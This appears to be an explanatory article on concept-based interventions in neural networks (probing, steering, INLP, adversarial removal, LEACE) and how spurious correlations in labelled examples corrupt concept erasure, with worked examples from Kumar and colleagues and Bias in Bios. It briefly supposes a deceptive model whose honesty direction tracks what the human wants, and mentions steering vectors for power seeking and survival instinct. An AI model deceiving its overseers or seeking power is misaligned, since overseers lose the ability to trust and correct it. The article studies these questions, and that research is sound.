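# Spurious correlations and contested labels in concept-based interventions on neural networks

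## How labelled examples become a change inside a model

Concept-based interventions change a neural network's behaviour by altering its internal representation of a property that people can name, such as the gender of the person a text describes, a bone spur in an x-ray, or the honesty of a chatbot's answer. Researchers use them to remove information a model should not rely on, to push a language model towards or away from some behaviour, and to correct a model's mistakes by hand. Most of the methods locate the property from examples that people or other models have labelled. The examples with the label may differ from the rest in another way too, in which case the intervention changes both properties. People may also disagree about which examples deserve the label.

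A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer. In a language model the list can have 4,096 entries or more. Single entries rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. They tend to respond to several unrelated features, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers therefore treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space.

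A concept here is any property of inputs or behaviour that people can name. A concept label marks whether, or how far, an example has that property. A task label is the answer the model should predict. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses knee x-rays, for example. The task label is a radiologist's grade for the severity of arthritis, and the concept labels include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

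### From labels to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe one basic method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped" inside an image classifier, an analyst collects photographs of striped things (some of the paper's experiments needed only about 30) and a set of random photographs for contrast. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier on them to tell the sets apart. She never writes down what a stripe is, so the two sets alone define the concept.

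That simple classifier is a linear probe. Write h for an activation. The probe computes a score

w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. A positive score means "concept present". Training adjusts w and b until the predictions match the concept labels as well as they can. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and w stands perpendicular to it, so moving an activation along w raises the score fastest. Kim and colleagues took this w as the concept direction and named it a concept activation vector.

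The other common recipe, difference in means, has no training step:

v = (average h of the positive examples) − (average h of the negative examples)

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers on controlling language models through their representations, lists this method among the popular ones. If the examples come as matched pairs, written to differ as far as possible only in the concept, v is the average of the differences within pairs. Wehner and colleagues prefer such pairs where researchers can get them, because unrelated positive and negative examples are more likely to differ in other ways too. A language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to pick one token's activation, often the last,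 or average over all of them.

Both methods use only activations and labels, but they can give different results. The vector v contains every average difference between the two groups, whatever its source, while a probe gives weight to whatever helps separate them.

### Three interventions and the labels they need

Erasure removes the information about a concept. The simplest version projects the activation onto the space perpendicular to the concept direction:

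h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The fraction measures how far h extends along w, and the subtraction removes that much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this formula for a test in which researchers erase a property and check whether the model's performance drops. *LEACE* (2023) describes an eraser that makes the average squared change to the activations as small as possible among erasers of its kind. To do this for a concept with two values, it rescales the activations so that they spread equally in all directions, removes a single direction, and then undoes the rescaling. Researchers need concept labels to fit an eraser, but can then run it on unlabelled inputs. An "oracle" variant of LEACE makes a finer edit, but needs the concept label of each input it edits.

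Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. The direction can be v or the weights of a probe. Again, the labels are used only to find the direction. The model then receives the same push on every input, whether or not the input already shows the concept.

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model first predicts a short list of named concepts, then computes the task label from that list alone. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is really an artefact of the image can overwrite the value, and the model recomputes the severity grade. This method requires more labelling than the other two interventions because every training example needs concept labels as well as a task label, and whoever makes a correction has to know the true value. The part of the network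 that predicts the concepts learns them from labelled examples, as a probe does, but the method doesn't use a direction. Koh and colleagues note that a correction only makes sense if the predicted concepts correspond to the true ones. They add that accuracy on examples held back from training, the usual check, can be high for a model that relies on a spurious correlation if those examples are skewed too.

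### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is an association in the data that predicts a label but is not part of what the label should capture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes how one can affect an "age" direction built for an image generator from pairs of prompts. If the young people in the prompts are mostly women and the old people mostly men, steering along the direction changes the person's gender along with their age. Similarly, *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes a direction computed from pictures of airplanes that also captures sky.

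To say how strong such an association is, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define a predictive correlation, κ. For two labels that each take the value +1 or −1,

κ = (number of examples on which the labels agree) / (number of examples)

In balanced data, κ = 0.5 means that the two labels have no association, and κ = 1 means that they always match. In unbalanced data, unrelated labels can have a higher κ. For example, if each label is +1 on 90% of examples and the two are unrelated, they still agree 82% of the time.

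Kumar and colleagues measure κ between a concept label and a task label, but κ can also be measured between a concept and any nuisance, meaning a property the researcher did not intend to change. What counts as a nuisance depends on the researcher's purpose. Profession is a nuisance when the goal is to erase gender from biographies, and the roles reverse when the goal is to erase profession.

### An example with two numbers

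Suppose a model's activation has only two entries, h = (c, s), where c is the concept and s is a nuisance variable. Each entry is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, and c = s in a share κ of them.

Among the positive examples, the first entry always equals 1. The second equals +1 on a share κ of them and −1 on the rest, so it averages κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1. The negative examples give the same numbers with the signs reversed. The difference in means is therefore

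v = (2, 2(2κ − 1))

At κ = 0.5 this is (2, 0), with no nuisance component. At κ = 0.9 it is (2, 1.6). The cosine of the angle between two directions is a standard measure of how well they line up, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between (2, 1.6) and the true concept direction (1, 0) is 2/√6.56, or 0.78, so they are about 39 degrees apart even though all the labels in this dataset are correct.

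Here is what steering (with α = 1) and erasure along (2, 1.6) do to the four possible activations.

| Activation (c, s) | Share of examples | After steering | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 45% | (3, 2.6) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| (+1, −1) | 5% | (3, 0.6) | (0.88, −1.10) |
| (−1, +1) | 5% | (1, 2.6) | (−0.88, 1.10) |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | (1, 0.6) | (0.10, −0.12) |

Steering moves the nuisance by 0.8 for every unit it moves the concept. In the last row, it moves the concept from −1 to +1, as intended, but also moves the nuisance from −1 to +0.6, which changes its sign. If s were the gender in the age example, the picture would now show someone of the other gender. In the third row, the nuisance starts at +1 and ends at 2.6, a value that occurs nowhere in the data.

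Erasure goes wrong less obviously, by changing the nuisance s, which it was meant to leave alone. The nuisance shrinks from 1 to 0.12 on nine examples out of ten and grows slightly on the rest. A later layer that used only s now receives a number that depends on the concept. For the same s, that number is 0.12 if c is +1 and 1.10 if c is −1. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with profession and gender as the two dimensions. In their example, projecting out the direction found by a slanted gender probe turns a fair profession classifier into an unfair one.

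The concept is not fully erased either. Erasure gives the positive and negative groups the same average, which is what linear erasers aim for with a two-valued concept. This guarantees that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the error measures that training normally minimises. But the sign of the second entry still equals s, so guessing the concept from that sign is right in the 90% of examples where s agrees with c. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that even when group averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative about which of two examples ranks higher. In this example, a random positive outranks a random negative 81% of the time. The rescaling in LEACE does not help with the nuisance, because it turns (c, s) into (0, s − 0.8c), which mixes the two just as thoroughly.

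A linear probe does better in the ideal case. The first entry predicts the label perfectly and the examples include all four combinations, so a probe fitted by least squares finds (1, 0) even at κ = 0.9. But if the first entry also contains random noise with a variance of 0.36, so that the model represents the concept a little unclearly, the same probe finds a direction proportional to (1, 0.8), which is also the direction of the difference in means. Kumar and colleagues prove that probes can pick up correlated features even when the concept's own features would suffice.

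Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran something close to the two-number example on a real language model. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. (This is not quite κ = 0.9, because 90% is the share of one topic and not the agreement of two labels.) As the steering direction they used the concept's average activation minus the average over all the concept classes. With the skewed set, the cosine between this direction and the topic direction reached 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the nuisance in the two-number example. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the known topic labels to subtract the topic direction, the score rose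 to 0.583. So the skewed examples did contain the concept, and the loss came from the topic mixed in with it.

### Failures with other causes

Random labelling errors have little effect on the direction. If an annotator flips a tenth of the labels at random in the balanced version of the example, the difference in means shrinks from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0). It still points the right way, and a larger α makes up for the shorter length.

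Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found the same pattern in language models. They built steering vectors for six behaviours, such as power seeking and survival instinct, from 800 pairs of answers each, and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs. Swapping the positive and negative answers or inserting strings of random characters mostly shortened the vector. Inserting pairs that demonstrated a different behaviour turned the vector towards that behaviour, and steering then produced some of it too. This last kind of corruption is the most similar to a spurious correlation, because the unwanted examples all shift the vector in the same direction and averaging cannot cancel them.

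A model may also not represent the concept at all. Wehner and colleagues point out that these methods can only use what the network has already learned. Skewed data can hide this problem. If the activation in the example held s but not c, a probe for c would still reach 90% accuracy at κ = 0.9, and the difference in means would still give a sizeable vector that reflected only s. With balanced data, the probe's accuracy would fall to chance and the vector to zero. Because even randomly chosen images produce some vector, Kim and colleagues retrain theirs, typically 500 times, against fresh random images and keep only concepts that give consistent results. This catches vectors produced by noise, but would not catch a nuisance present in the positive examples in every run.

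Overlap between directions inside the model is the hardest case to distinguish from spurious correlation. Suppose the activation is c·a + s·b, where a and b are the model's directions for the two properties. Balanced examples recover a correctly. But if a and b are not perpendicular, adding a to an activation also changes its component along b, and rebalancing the labelled examples cannot prevent this. Some overlap is natural. Kim and colleagues mention that the vectors for brown hair and black hair are far from perpendicular.

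The correlation can also come from the data the model was trained on. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained three image models on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The first model saw every combination of colour and shape equally often. For the second, only triangles could be red, and for the third, all triangles were red and no other shape was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first model and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as each was to itself.

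Nicolson and colleagues then checked how much "red" contributed to the second model's recognition of striped triangles, using the sensitivity test that Kim and colleagues had designed their vectors for. The test gave red a high score. But colour has no bearing on that class, and the model had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably did not use red and that the score came from the overlap between the vectors.

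### How the field states the difficulty

In their collection of open problems in research into the internal workings of neural networks, Sharkey and colleagues describe two limitations of probes. First, probes need labelled examples, which require carefully chosen data and a concept precise enough to label well. Researchers can therefore only use probes to find concepts they were already looking for. Second, probes detect correlation, so an activation can predict a concept without playing any part in how the network uses that concept. Because activations have so many dimensions, there is a considerable risk that the correlation is spurious. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening on the model and by trying the probe on data unlike its training set. Barez and colleagues repeated the warning about correlation in November 2026,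 giving the example that a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

Wehner and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when the direction is used. They write that current methods mostly cannot separate correlated concepts, so the direction also captures the unwanted concept and using it steers both. According to them, this can happen because two concepts occur together in the examples or tend to activate at the same time inside the model. It can also happen in methods that search for a direction by scoring the model's outputs, if both concepts raise the score.

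They distinguish this from what they call concept misspecification, where the examples or the scoring pick out something other than the concept the researcher intended. For example, a researcher instructs a model to be honest in one set of prompts and dishonest in another, and hopes that the difference in activations reflects the model's own intention to be honest. In a model that was trying to deceive, the same prompts might instead activate a representation of "The human wants me to be honest", and steering along that would have a different effect. The direction can be wrong in this way even if the labels are balanced against every known nuisance variable.

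In 2025 Wehner and colleagues described spurious correlation and misspecification as plausible hypotheses that had no empirical evidence yet. This slightly understated the evidence on correlation, since Kumar and colleagues had already measured the damage in text classifiers. Xenos and colleagues have now produced it deliberately in steering vectors. Misspecification is harder to test. An experimenter needs only two sets of labels to plant a correlation, but she has to know the right concept to show that a direction represents the wrong one, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what a word like "toxic" means.

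## Removing gender, race or negation words from a text classifier

The argument about spurious correlation in concept-based interventions starts with a 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues. They planted correlations of this kind in four text datasets and measured the effect of trying to erase a concept. The paper covers two ways of erasing a concept, one that edits a finished model and one that works during training. Both use a probe to locate the concept, and they argue that both fail because the probe also picks up features of the task.

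People usually erase a concept from a text classifier to make it fairer. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced so that the writer's race had no association with sentiment. A second classifier, trained on the network's activations, still predicted the writer's race correctly for 64.5% of tweets, compared with 50% by chance. (The race labels were themselves predicted from the writer's location and choice of words.) A hiring or credit model trained on free text could pick up the same information, and in real data race might well be associated with the task label.

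### Repeated projection

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, edits a model after training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it. For a concept with two values it goes like this:

1. Run labelled texts through the model and collect the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the concept label, and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
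3. Remove the component along ŵ from every activation: h′ = (I − ŵŵᵀ)h. This is the projection from the previous section in matrix form.
4. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again. Stop when no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label.

The null space in the name is the set of activations that the probe's weights map to zero. Repeating the projection is necessary because one round usually leaves other directions that still predict the concept. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0%, and Ravfogel and colleagues claim protection only against linear classifiers. When the model is used for a task, they retrain only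 its last layer, using the projected activations.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal tries to stop the concept from getting into the activations in the first place. The model has an encoder, which turns a text x into an activation h(x), and a task classifier on top of it. A probe, called the adversary, is trained alongside them. With L for the loss, the size of the prediction error that training tries to reduce, the two objectives are:

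adversary: minimise L(concept)

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(task) − L(concept)

The encoder is thus trained to increase the adversary's errors. Elazar and Goldberg placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient passed back to the encoder by −λ. The reversed gradient updates the encoder in a direction that makes the adversary less accurate, and λ controls how strongly.

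During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the same activations. When the adversary scored 49.0% on race, an attacker with the same architecture scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the main task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the attacker predicted race with 63.1% accuracy.

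They also tried skewed training data, for example with 80% of the positive tweets from men and 80% of the negative ones from women. In these experiments they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. Otherwise it could have done well on gender just by predicting sentiment, whether or not the activations contained gender. Kumar and colleagues used this same possibility to argue against the removal methods themselves.

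### Why a probe uses task features it does not need

Researchers already knew that a probe will use correlated features if they raise its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove a stronger claim, their Lemma 3.1, about a case where the correlated features can't raise its accuracy at all. The premises are mostly favourable to the probe:

- The activation splits cleanly into two sets of entries, h = (t, c). The task features t depend only on the task, and the concept features c only on the concept. The encoder that computes them is frozen.
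- The concept features predict the concept label perfectly. Some linear score on c alone puts every positive example on one side and every negative example on the other.
- The task features also separate the hardest examples by concept label. The hardest examples are the ones closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses c alone. This is the only place where spurious correlation enters.
- The activations are centred on zero, and the probe is a maximum-margin classifier, meaning that its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example.

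The probe's score therefore has the form w_t · t + w_c · c with w_t ≠ 0, so the probe uses the task features.

A small example shows why. Describe each biography by two numbers, (profession, gender). A positive first number means nurse and a negative one surgeon, and a positive second number means woman and a negative one man. Suppose the training set has these four kinds of biography:

| Biography | Activation | Distance from boundary, clean probe (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, slanted probe (0.6, 0.8) |
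|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.75, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Male surgeon | (−0.75, −1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Female surgeon | (−0.75, 3) | 3 | 1.95 |
| Male nurse | (0.75, −3) | 3 | 1.95 |

Both probes classify every gender correctly, but maximum-margin training picks the slanted one because its margin is 1.25 and the clean probe's is 1. No other direction has a larger margin, since 1.25 is the full length of the vector (0.75, 1). The female nurses and male surgeons are the hardest examples, and profession helps to tell them apart. The other two groups are farther from the clean probe's boundary, so the slanted probe can bring them closer without reducing the margin.

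The number of biographies of each kind does not affect which way the probe slants. It would slant the same way even if female surgeons outnumbered female nurses by a hundred to one. The share of examples on which two labels agree, κ, is therefore only a rough guide to when the lemma applies.

The general proof tilts the clean probe in the same manner. Let w be its weights on c, scaled so that the hardest examples score exactly +1 or −1, and let e be a direction of length 1 along which their task features separate. The tilted score is

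α(w · c) + √(1 − α²) ‖w‖ (e · t)

with α slightly below 1. The weights have the same total length as before, so the margin grows if every example now scores beyond ±1 on its correct side. At α = 0.99, a hardest example loses 0.01 from the first term, while the factor √(1 − α²) in the second is already 0.14. As α approaches 1 the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so a small enough tilt always pays. The other examples started beyond ±1, and a small tilt keeps them there.

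Kumar and colleagues also show that when the concept takes up a single entry, the premise about the hardest examples is necessary as well as sufficient. The lemma also applies to the task classifier, which will use concept features it does not need if they help to separate the task's hardest examples.

### What projection does to a fair classifier

A profession classifier that uses only the first number gives the same output for men and women with the same profession value. Suppose someone runs one round of INLP on it with the slanted gender probe (0.6, 0.8).

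A female nurse at (0.5, 2) gets a probe score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9. Subtracting 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) moves her to (−0.64, 0.48). A male nurse at (0.5, −2) gets a score of −1.3, and the same projection moves him to (1.28, −0.96). Both had a profession value of 0.5 before the projection. Now the classifier labels the woman a surgeon, and it labels the man a nurse with higher confidence than before.

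For any starting point, the new profession value is 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender. The classifier did not use gender before the attempt to remove it, but afterward it gives gender three quarters as much weight as profession.

Theorem 3.2 states this for any number of entries. With the probe's weights scaled to length 1 and split into ŵ_t and ŵ_c, one projection gives

t′ = t − (ŵ_t · t + ŵ_c · c) ŵ_t

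c′ = c − (ŵ_t · t + ŵ_c · c) ŵ_c

If both sets of weights are non-zero, each new value depends on both old ones, which Kumar and colleagues call mixing. If the probe uses only task features (ŵ_c = 0), the projection damages t and leaves the concept untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this second case very unlikely, because the task features would have to predict the concept label on all the data, with a larger margin than any probe that uses the concept features.

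Further rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection sends many different activations to the same point. In the example, every activation now lies on one line, and retraining the last layer can't recover profession from the only number left, 0.8 × profession − 0.6 × gender. (A real model has hundreds of entries, some of which may still hold the task information, so retraining may recover more.) A second round along the remaining direction would leave (0, 0) for everybody. The theorem's other half generalises this step. Each round shortens an activation if it still has some length along the new probe's direction, so enough rounds can destroy everything in it.

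### Why the adversary misses the concept

Theorem 3.3 is about adversarial removal. Kumar and colleagues again assume a frozen, cleanly divided activation, and let the method train one linear layer on top of it. Since a linear task classifier only needs one direction, they reduce that layer's output to a single number

ζ = w_t · t + w_c · c

which both the task classifier and the adversary use. The desired solution has w_c = 0.

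The theorem's first claim is that there is another solution, with w_c ≠ 0, that has a larger margin on the task and gives the adversary the same accuracy. The larger margin follows from applying the lemma to the task classifier. The adversary's accuracy is the same because both solutions classify the task perfectly, so ζ has the same sign for every example under both, and an adversary that relies on the sign of ζ makes the same predictions.

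Suppose the (profession, gender) coordinates are (0.5, 0.5) for female nurses, (2, −1) for male nurses, (−0.5, −0.5) for male surgeons and (−2, 1) for female surgeons. If ζ is profession alone, the margin on the task is 0.5. If ζ = 0.8 × profession + 0.6 × gender, the female nurses score 0.7 and the male nurses 1.0, so the margin is 0.7. With equal numbers in all four groups, an adversary that predicts gender from the sign of ζ is right half the time in both cases. By this measure, gender has been completely removed even when it has a large weight in ζ.

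The second claim is that training can move the classifier away from the desired solution even if it starts there. This claim needs stronger assumptions. The concept label must match the task label on the task's hardest examples, and the concept features must help the task more on those examples than they help the adversary on its own hardest examples. A small weight on the concept then improves the combined objective.

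### Experiments with clean classifiers

Nobody knows how much an ordinary model relies on a concept, so it is hard to judge whether an eraser removed the right thing. Kumar and colleagues therefore started with classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each one on examples that all had the same concept label, so the concept could not help and erasing it should change nothing.

| Dataset | Task label | Concept to erase | Examples used for the clean classifier |
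|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" | Sentence pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains number words | Sentence length | Sentences of one length |

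In MultiNLI the correlation occurs naturally, because sentences that contradict another sentence often contain a negation word. For the real datasets, the researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the task. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP with probes trained on datasets of different κ.

On MultiNLI, the classifier ended at chance accuracy for every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60%. On the synthetic text, it fell to 50% for every κ, and faster for higher κ. The activations did not shrink to zero on the real data, probably because they also contained features unrelated to the concept label, which the probes would not learn to use.

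Even someone who stops INLP as soon as accuracy on the task starts to fall can end up with a classifier that depends more on the concept than the original did. In the synthetic text, where the concept is sentence length, an experimenter can test this by adding or removing a meaningless filler word and measuring how far the classifier's predicted probability moves. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after six or seven rounds. By then, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

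For real text, where nobody can simply edit an author's gender, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority examples, the ones that break the usual pairing between task label and concept label, such as contradictions without negation words. For a classifier f,

ψ(f) = |1 − (accuracy of f on the minority) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score's correlation with the effect of changing the length was 0.83 at one level of label noise and 0.95 at another. But the score also rises when a classifier gets worse at everything. In this example, a classifier that guesses at random would score 0.375 without using the concept. The score is therefore more informative about a classifier that still performs well overall.

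On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets it did not significantly reduce the score, and varying λ from 0.00001 to 2 did not bring the score to zero. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial removal to a clean classifier, on MultiNLI and on synthetic text with noisy labels, the score rose. This increase did not occur when the synthetic labels had no noise, and it was smaller with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off entries during training.

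The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI settled near κ instead of 50%. We would expect this even after perfect erasure, because the task features alone predict the concept label that well. But some of the concept could also remain at this accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether erasure was complete. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker avoids this problem because its data were balanced. Kumar and colleagues object to that attacker because a model may contain information about race without using it.

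### False verdicts in amnesic probing

Erasure can also test which properties a model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erase a property with INLP and check whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, they infer that the model was using the property.

The experiment used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before anything was removed. There were two controls. One removes an equal number of random directions, to test whether any removal of that size would have the same effect. The other gives the model the correct label of the erased property and retrains the last layer, to test whether this restores the lost accuracy.

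| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy with label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7% | 12% | 74% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12% | 56% | 93% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94% | 94% | 97% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT did not use it at that layer. Their conclusion about coarse part of speech is also fairly convincing. For dependency labels, removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much as INLP did, and supplying the label did not restore the original accuracy. They suggest that INLP had removed other features as well.

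Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers did not use the concept, but their accuracy fell after INLP, so the basic inference of amnesic probing, that they had used it, would be wrong. Kumar and colleagues report no run with the two controls, which might have changed the verdict in some cases. Removing random directions would not have helped, since it would probably do less harm than removing the task features. Giving back the concept label is a better check. Suppose κ = 0.8 and INLP has removed all the task features. A retrained classifier could then guess the task label from the concept label and be right 80% of the time. If it was originally right 90% of the time, the shortfall would reveal the error. At κ = 0.95, its accuracy would recover fully and the error would go undetected, so the check is less reliable when the correlation is stronger.

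A more precise erasure method helps with part of this. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases random removal hurt the model more than INLP did, so the test gave no usable result. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes only the difference in means. The model also regained more accuracy with these two methods when it was given the label back. But both methods compute their direction from the same labelled groups, so that direction can still contain a nuisance, as in the two-number example in the previous section.

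### How far the argument reaches

The proofs assume much more than any real model satisfies. Activations do not divide neatly into task and concept entries, and labels are rarely perfectly separable. But not all of these assumptions favour the conclusion. The clean division and perfect concept features make the probe's job easier, so the probe should hardly be more reliable without them. The maximum-margin assumption is a reasonable approximation because, on separable data, a probe trained long enough with the usual logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin solution. The assumption of a frozen encoder matters more for adversarial removal, which is meant to change the encoder. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the theory, and in their experiments on real text they trained the encoder together with the adversary.

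When κ was 0.5, probes on the three real datasets started at chance, which suggests that the clean classifiers' activations no longer contained the concept in a form a linear probe could use. This weakens the experiments, because INLP then had no concept to remove, and at higher κ the probes had only the task features to use. The test is legitimate, since a user may not know that the concept is absent, but the mistake is avoidable. Elazar and colleagues state that amnesic probing applies only if a probe can first predict the property, and a probe trained on balanced data would have shown that this condition was not met. The synthetic text is closer to the conditions of the lemma, because both labels were perfectly predictable from their own features. It is also where accuracy collapsed even at κ = 0.5, so balancing the labels does not always prevent the damage.

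Kumar and colleagues' main experiments also kept the task classifier frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer. In a further experiment on three of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every round. The damage was milder, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. With early stopping on the synthetic text at κ = 0.8, the retrained classifier's prediction changed by about 10 percentage points with sentence length, compared with 25 when it was frozen.

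Ravfogel and colleagues had already described a partial remedy. In each round, they trained the probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. In the example above, female nurses are at (0.75, 1) and male nurses are at (0.75, −3). Profession doesn't distinguish the two groups, so the maximum-margin probe is exactly (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves profession unchanged. Kumar and colleagues do not mention using this version.

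INLP's results on real tweets were mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove race from a sentiment classifier and varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in the training tweets. They measured fairness by how much the rate of correct predictions differed between the two racial groups within a sentiment class. When black authors wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, INLP reduced this gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some loss was expected, since the original classifier had used the correlation to predict sentiment. But a classifier trained on balanced tweets reached 76%, and 75% after INLP, so the method probably removed some information about sentiment from the skewed classifier as well. One possible reason is that the network itself had learned from skewed tweets and had already mixed race with sentiment, which no choice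 of probing examples can reverse.

Shauli Ravfogel, first author on *Null It Out*, later answered the criticism in a comment on the online post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*. He granted that in some constructions INLP finds a subspace substantially different from the true one, but said that the methods work in practice and that researchers can estimate how robust the subspace is, as in the experiments in *Amnesic Probing*. His reply and the critique are largely compatible. INLP does reduce unfairness on skewed data, as the results on tweets show, and anyone who measures only the fairness gap will see it work. The critique concerns what else INLP removes, and whether a fall in accuracy reveals anything about what the model used.

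Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. They ask that new methods pass the test they built for INLP, which requires leaving a clean classifier unchanged. Later work addressed parts of the problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a non-linear probe to avoid losing dimensions with each projection, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) looks for erasers that keep the task information while still blocking every linear probe. Kumar and colleagues instead point to writing a second version of each training text that changes only the concept, and training the classifier to represent both versions identically. This approach needs no probe, but it covers only the aspects of the concept that the rewritten texts vary. For a concept such as the author's gender, it is often unclear how to rewrite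 the text.

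## Removing gender from biographies while keeping the profession

INLP needs many rounds of projection, and each round can remove information about the task. Two newer erasers, LEACE and SPLINCE, need only one step and come with mathematical guarantees. Their developers tested both on short biographies labelled with profession and gender, a real-data counterpart to the nurses and surgeons in the previous section. The goal is to remove gender from the activations while keeping enough information to identify the person's profession. Because gender and profession are associated, someone has to decide how much of that association to remove.

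### Where the association comes from

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched a public archive of web pages for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies. Professors were the largest group, with 118,400, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. They used the job title in the first sentence as the task label, which a classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. They took the gender label from the pronouns, and note that this binary label leaves out people who fit neither value.

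Almost every occupation in the data has more of one gender than the other. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set are women. A simple classifier based on which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession really has. The difference between the two recognition rates is the true positive rate (TPR) gap. Across occupations, the gap in favour of women had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women.

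An obvious fix is to delete first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text. This narrowed the gaps and hardly changed the overall accuracy, but the correlation only fell to 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained a network to predict gender from the remaining words, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, and it was right 68.2% of the time. Because the sample was balanced, occupation can't explain this result, so the biographies of men and women with the same job title must be worded differently. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but too many others had some correlation with gender to delete them all. This is one reason to erase gender from the activations instead.

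### The condition for linear erasure

Let h be an activation, z the gender label, and σ the list of covariances between z and each entry of h. For a label with two values, σ is a multiple of the difference between the two groups' mean activations. As mentioned in the first section, when the group means are equal, which here means σ = 0, no linear classifier can predict z better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves this and the converse.

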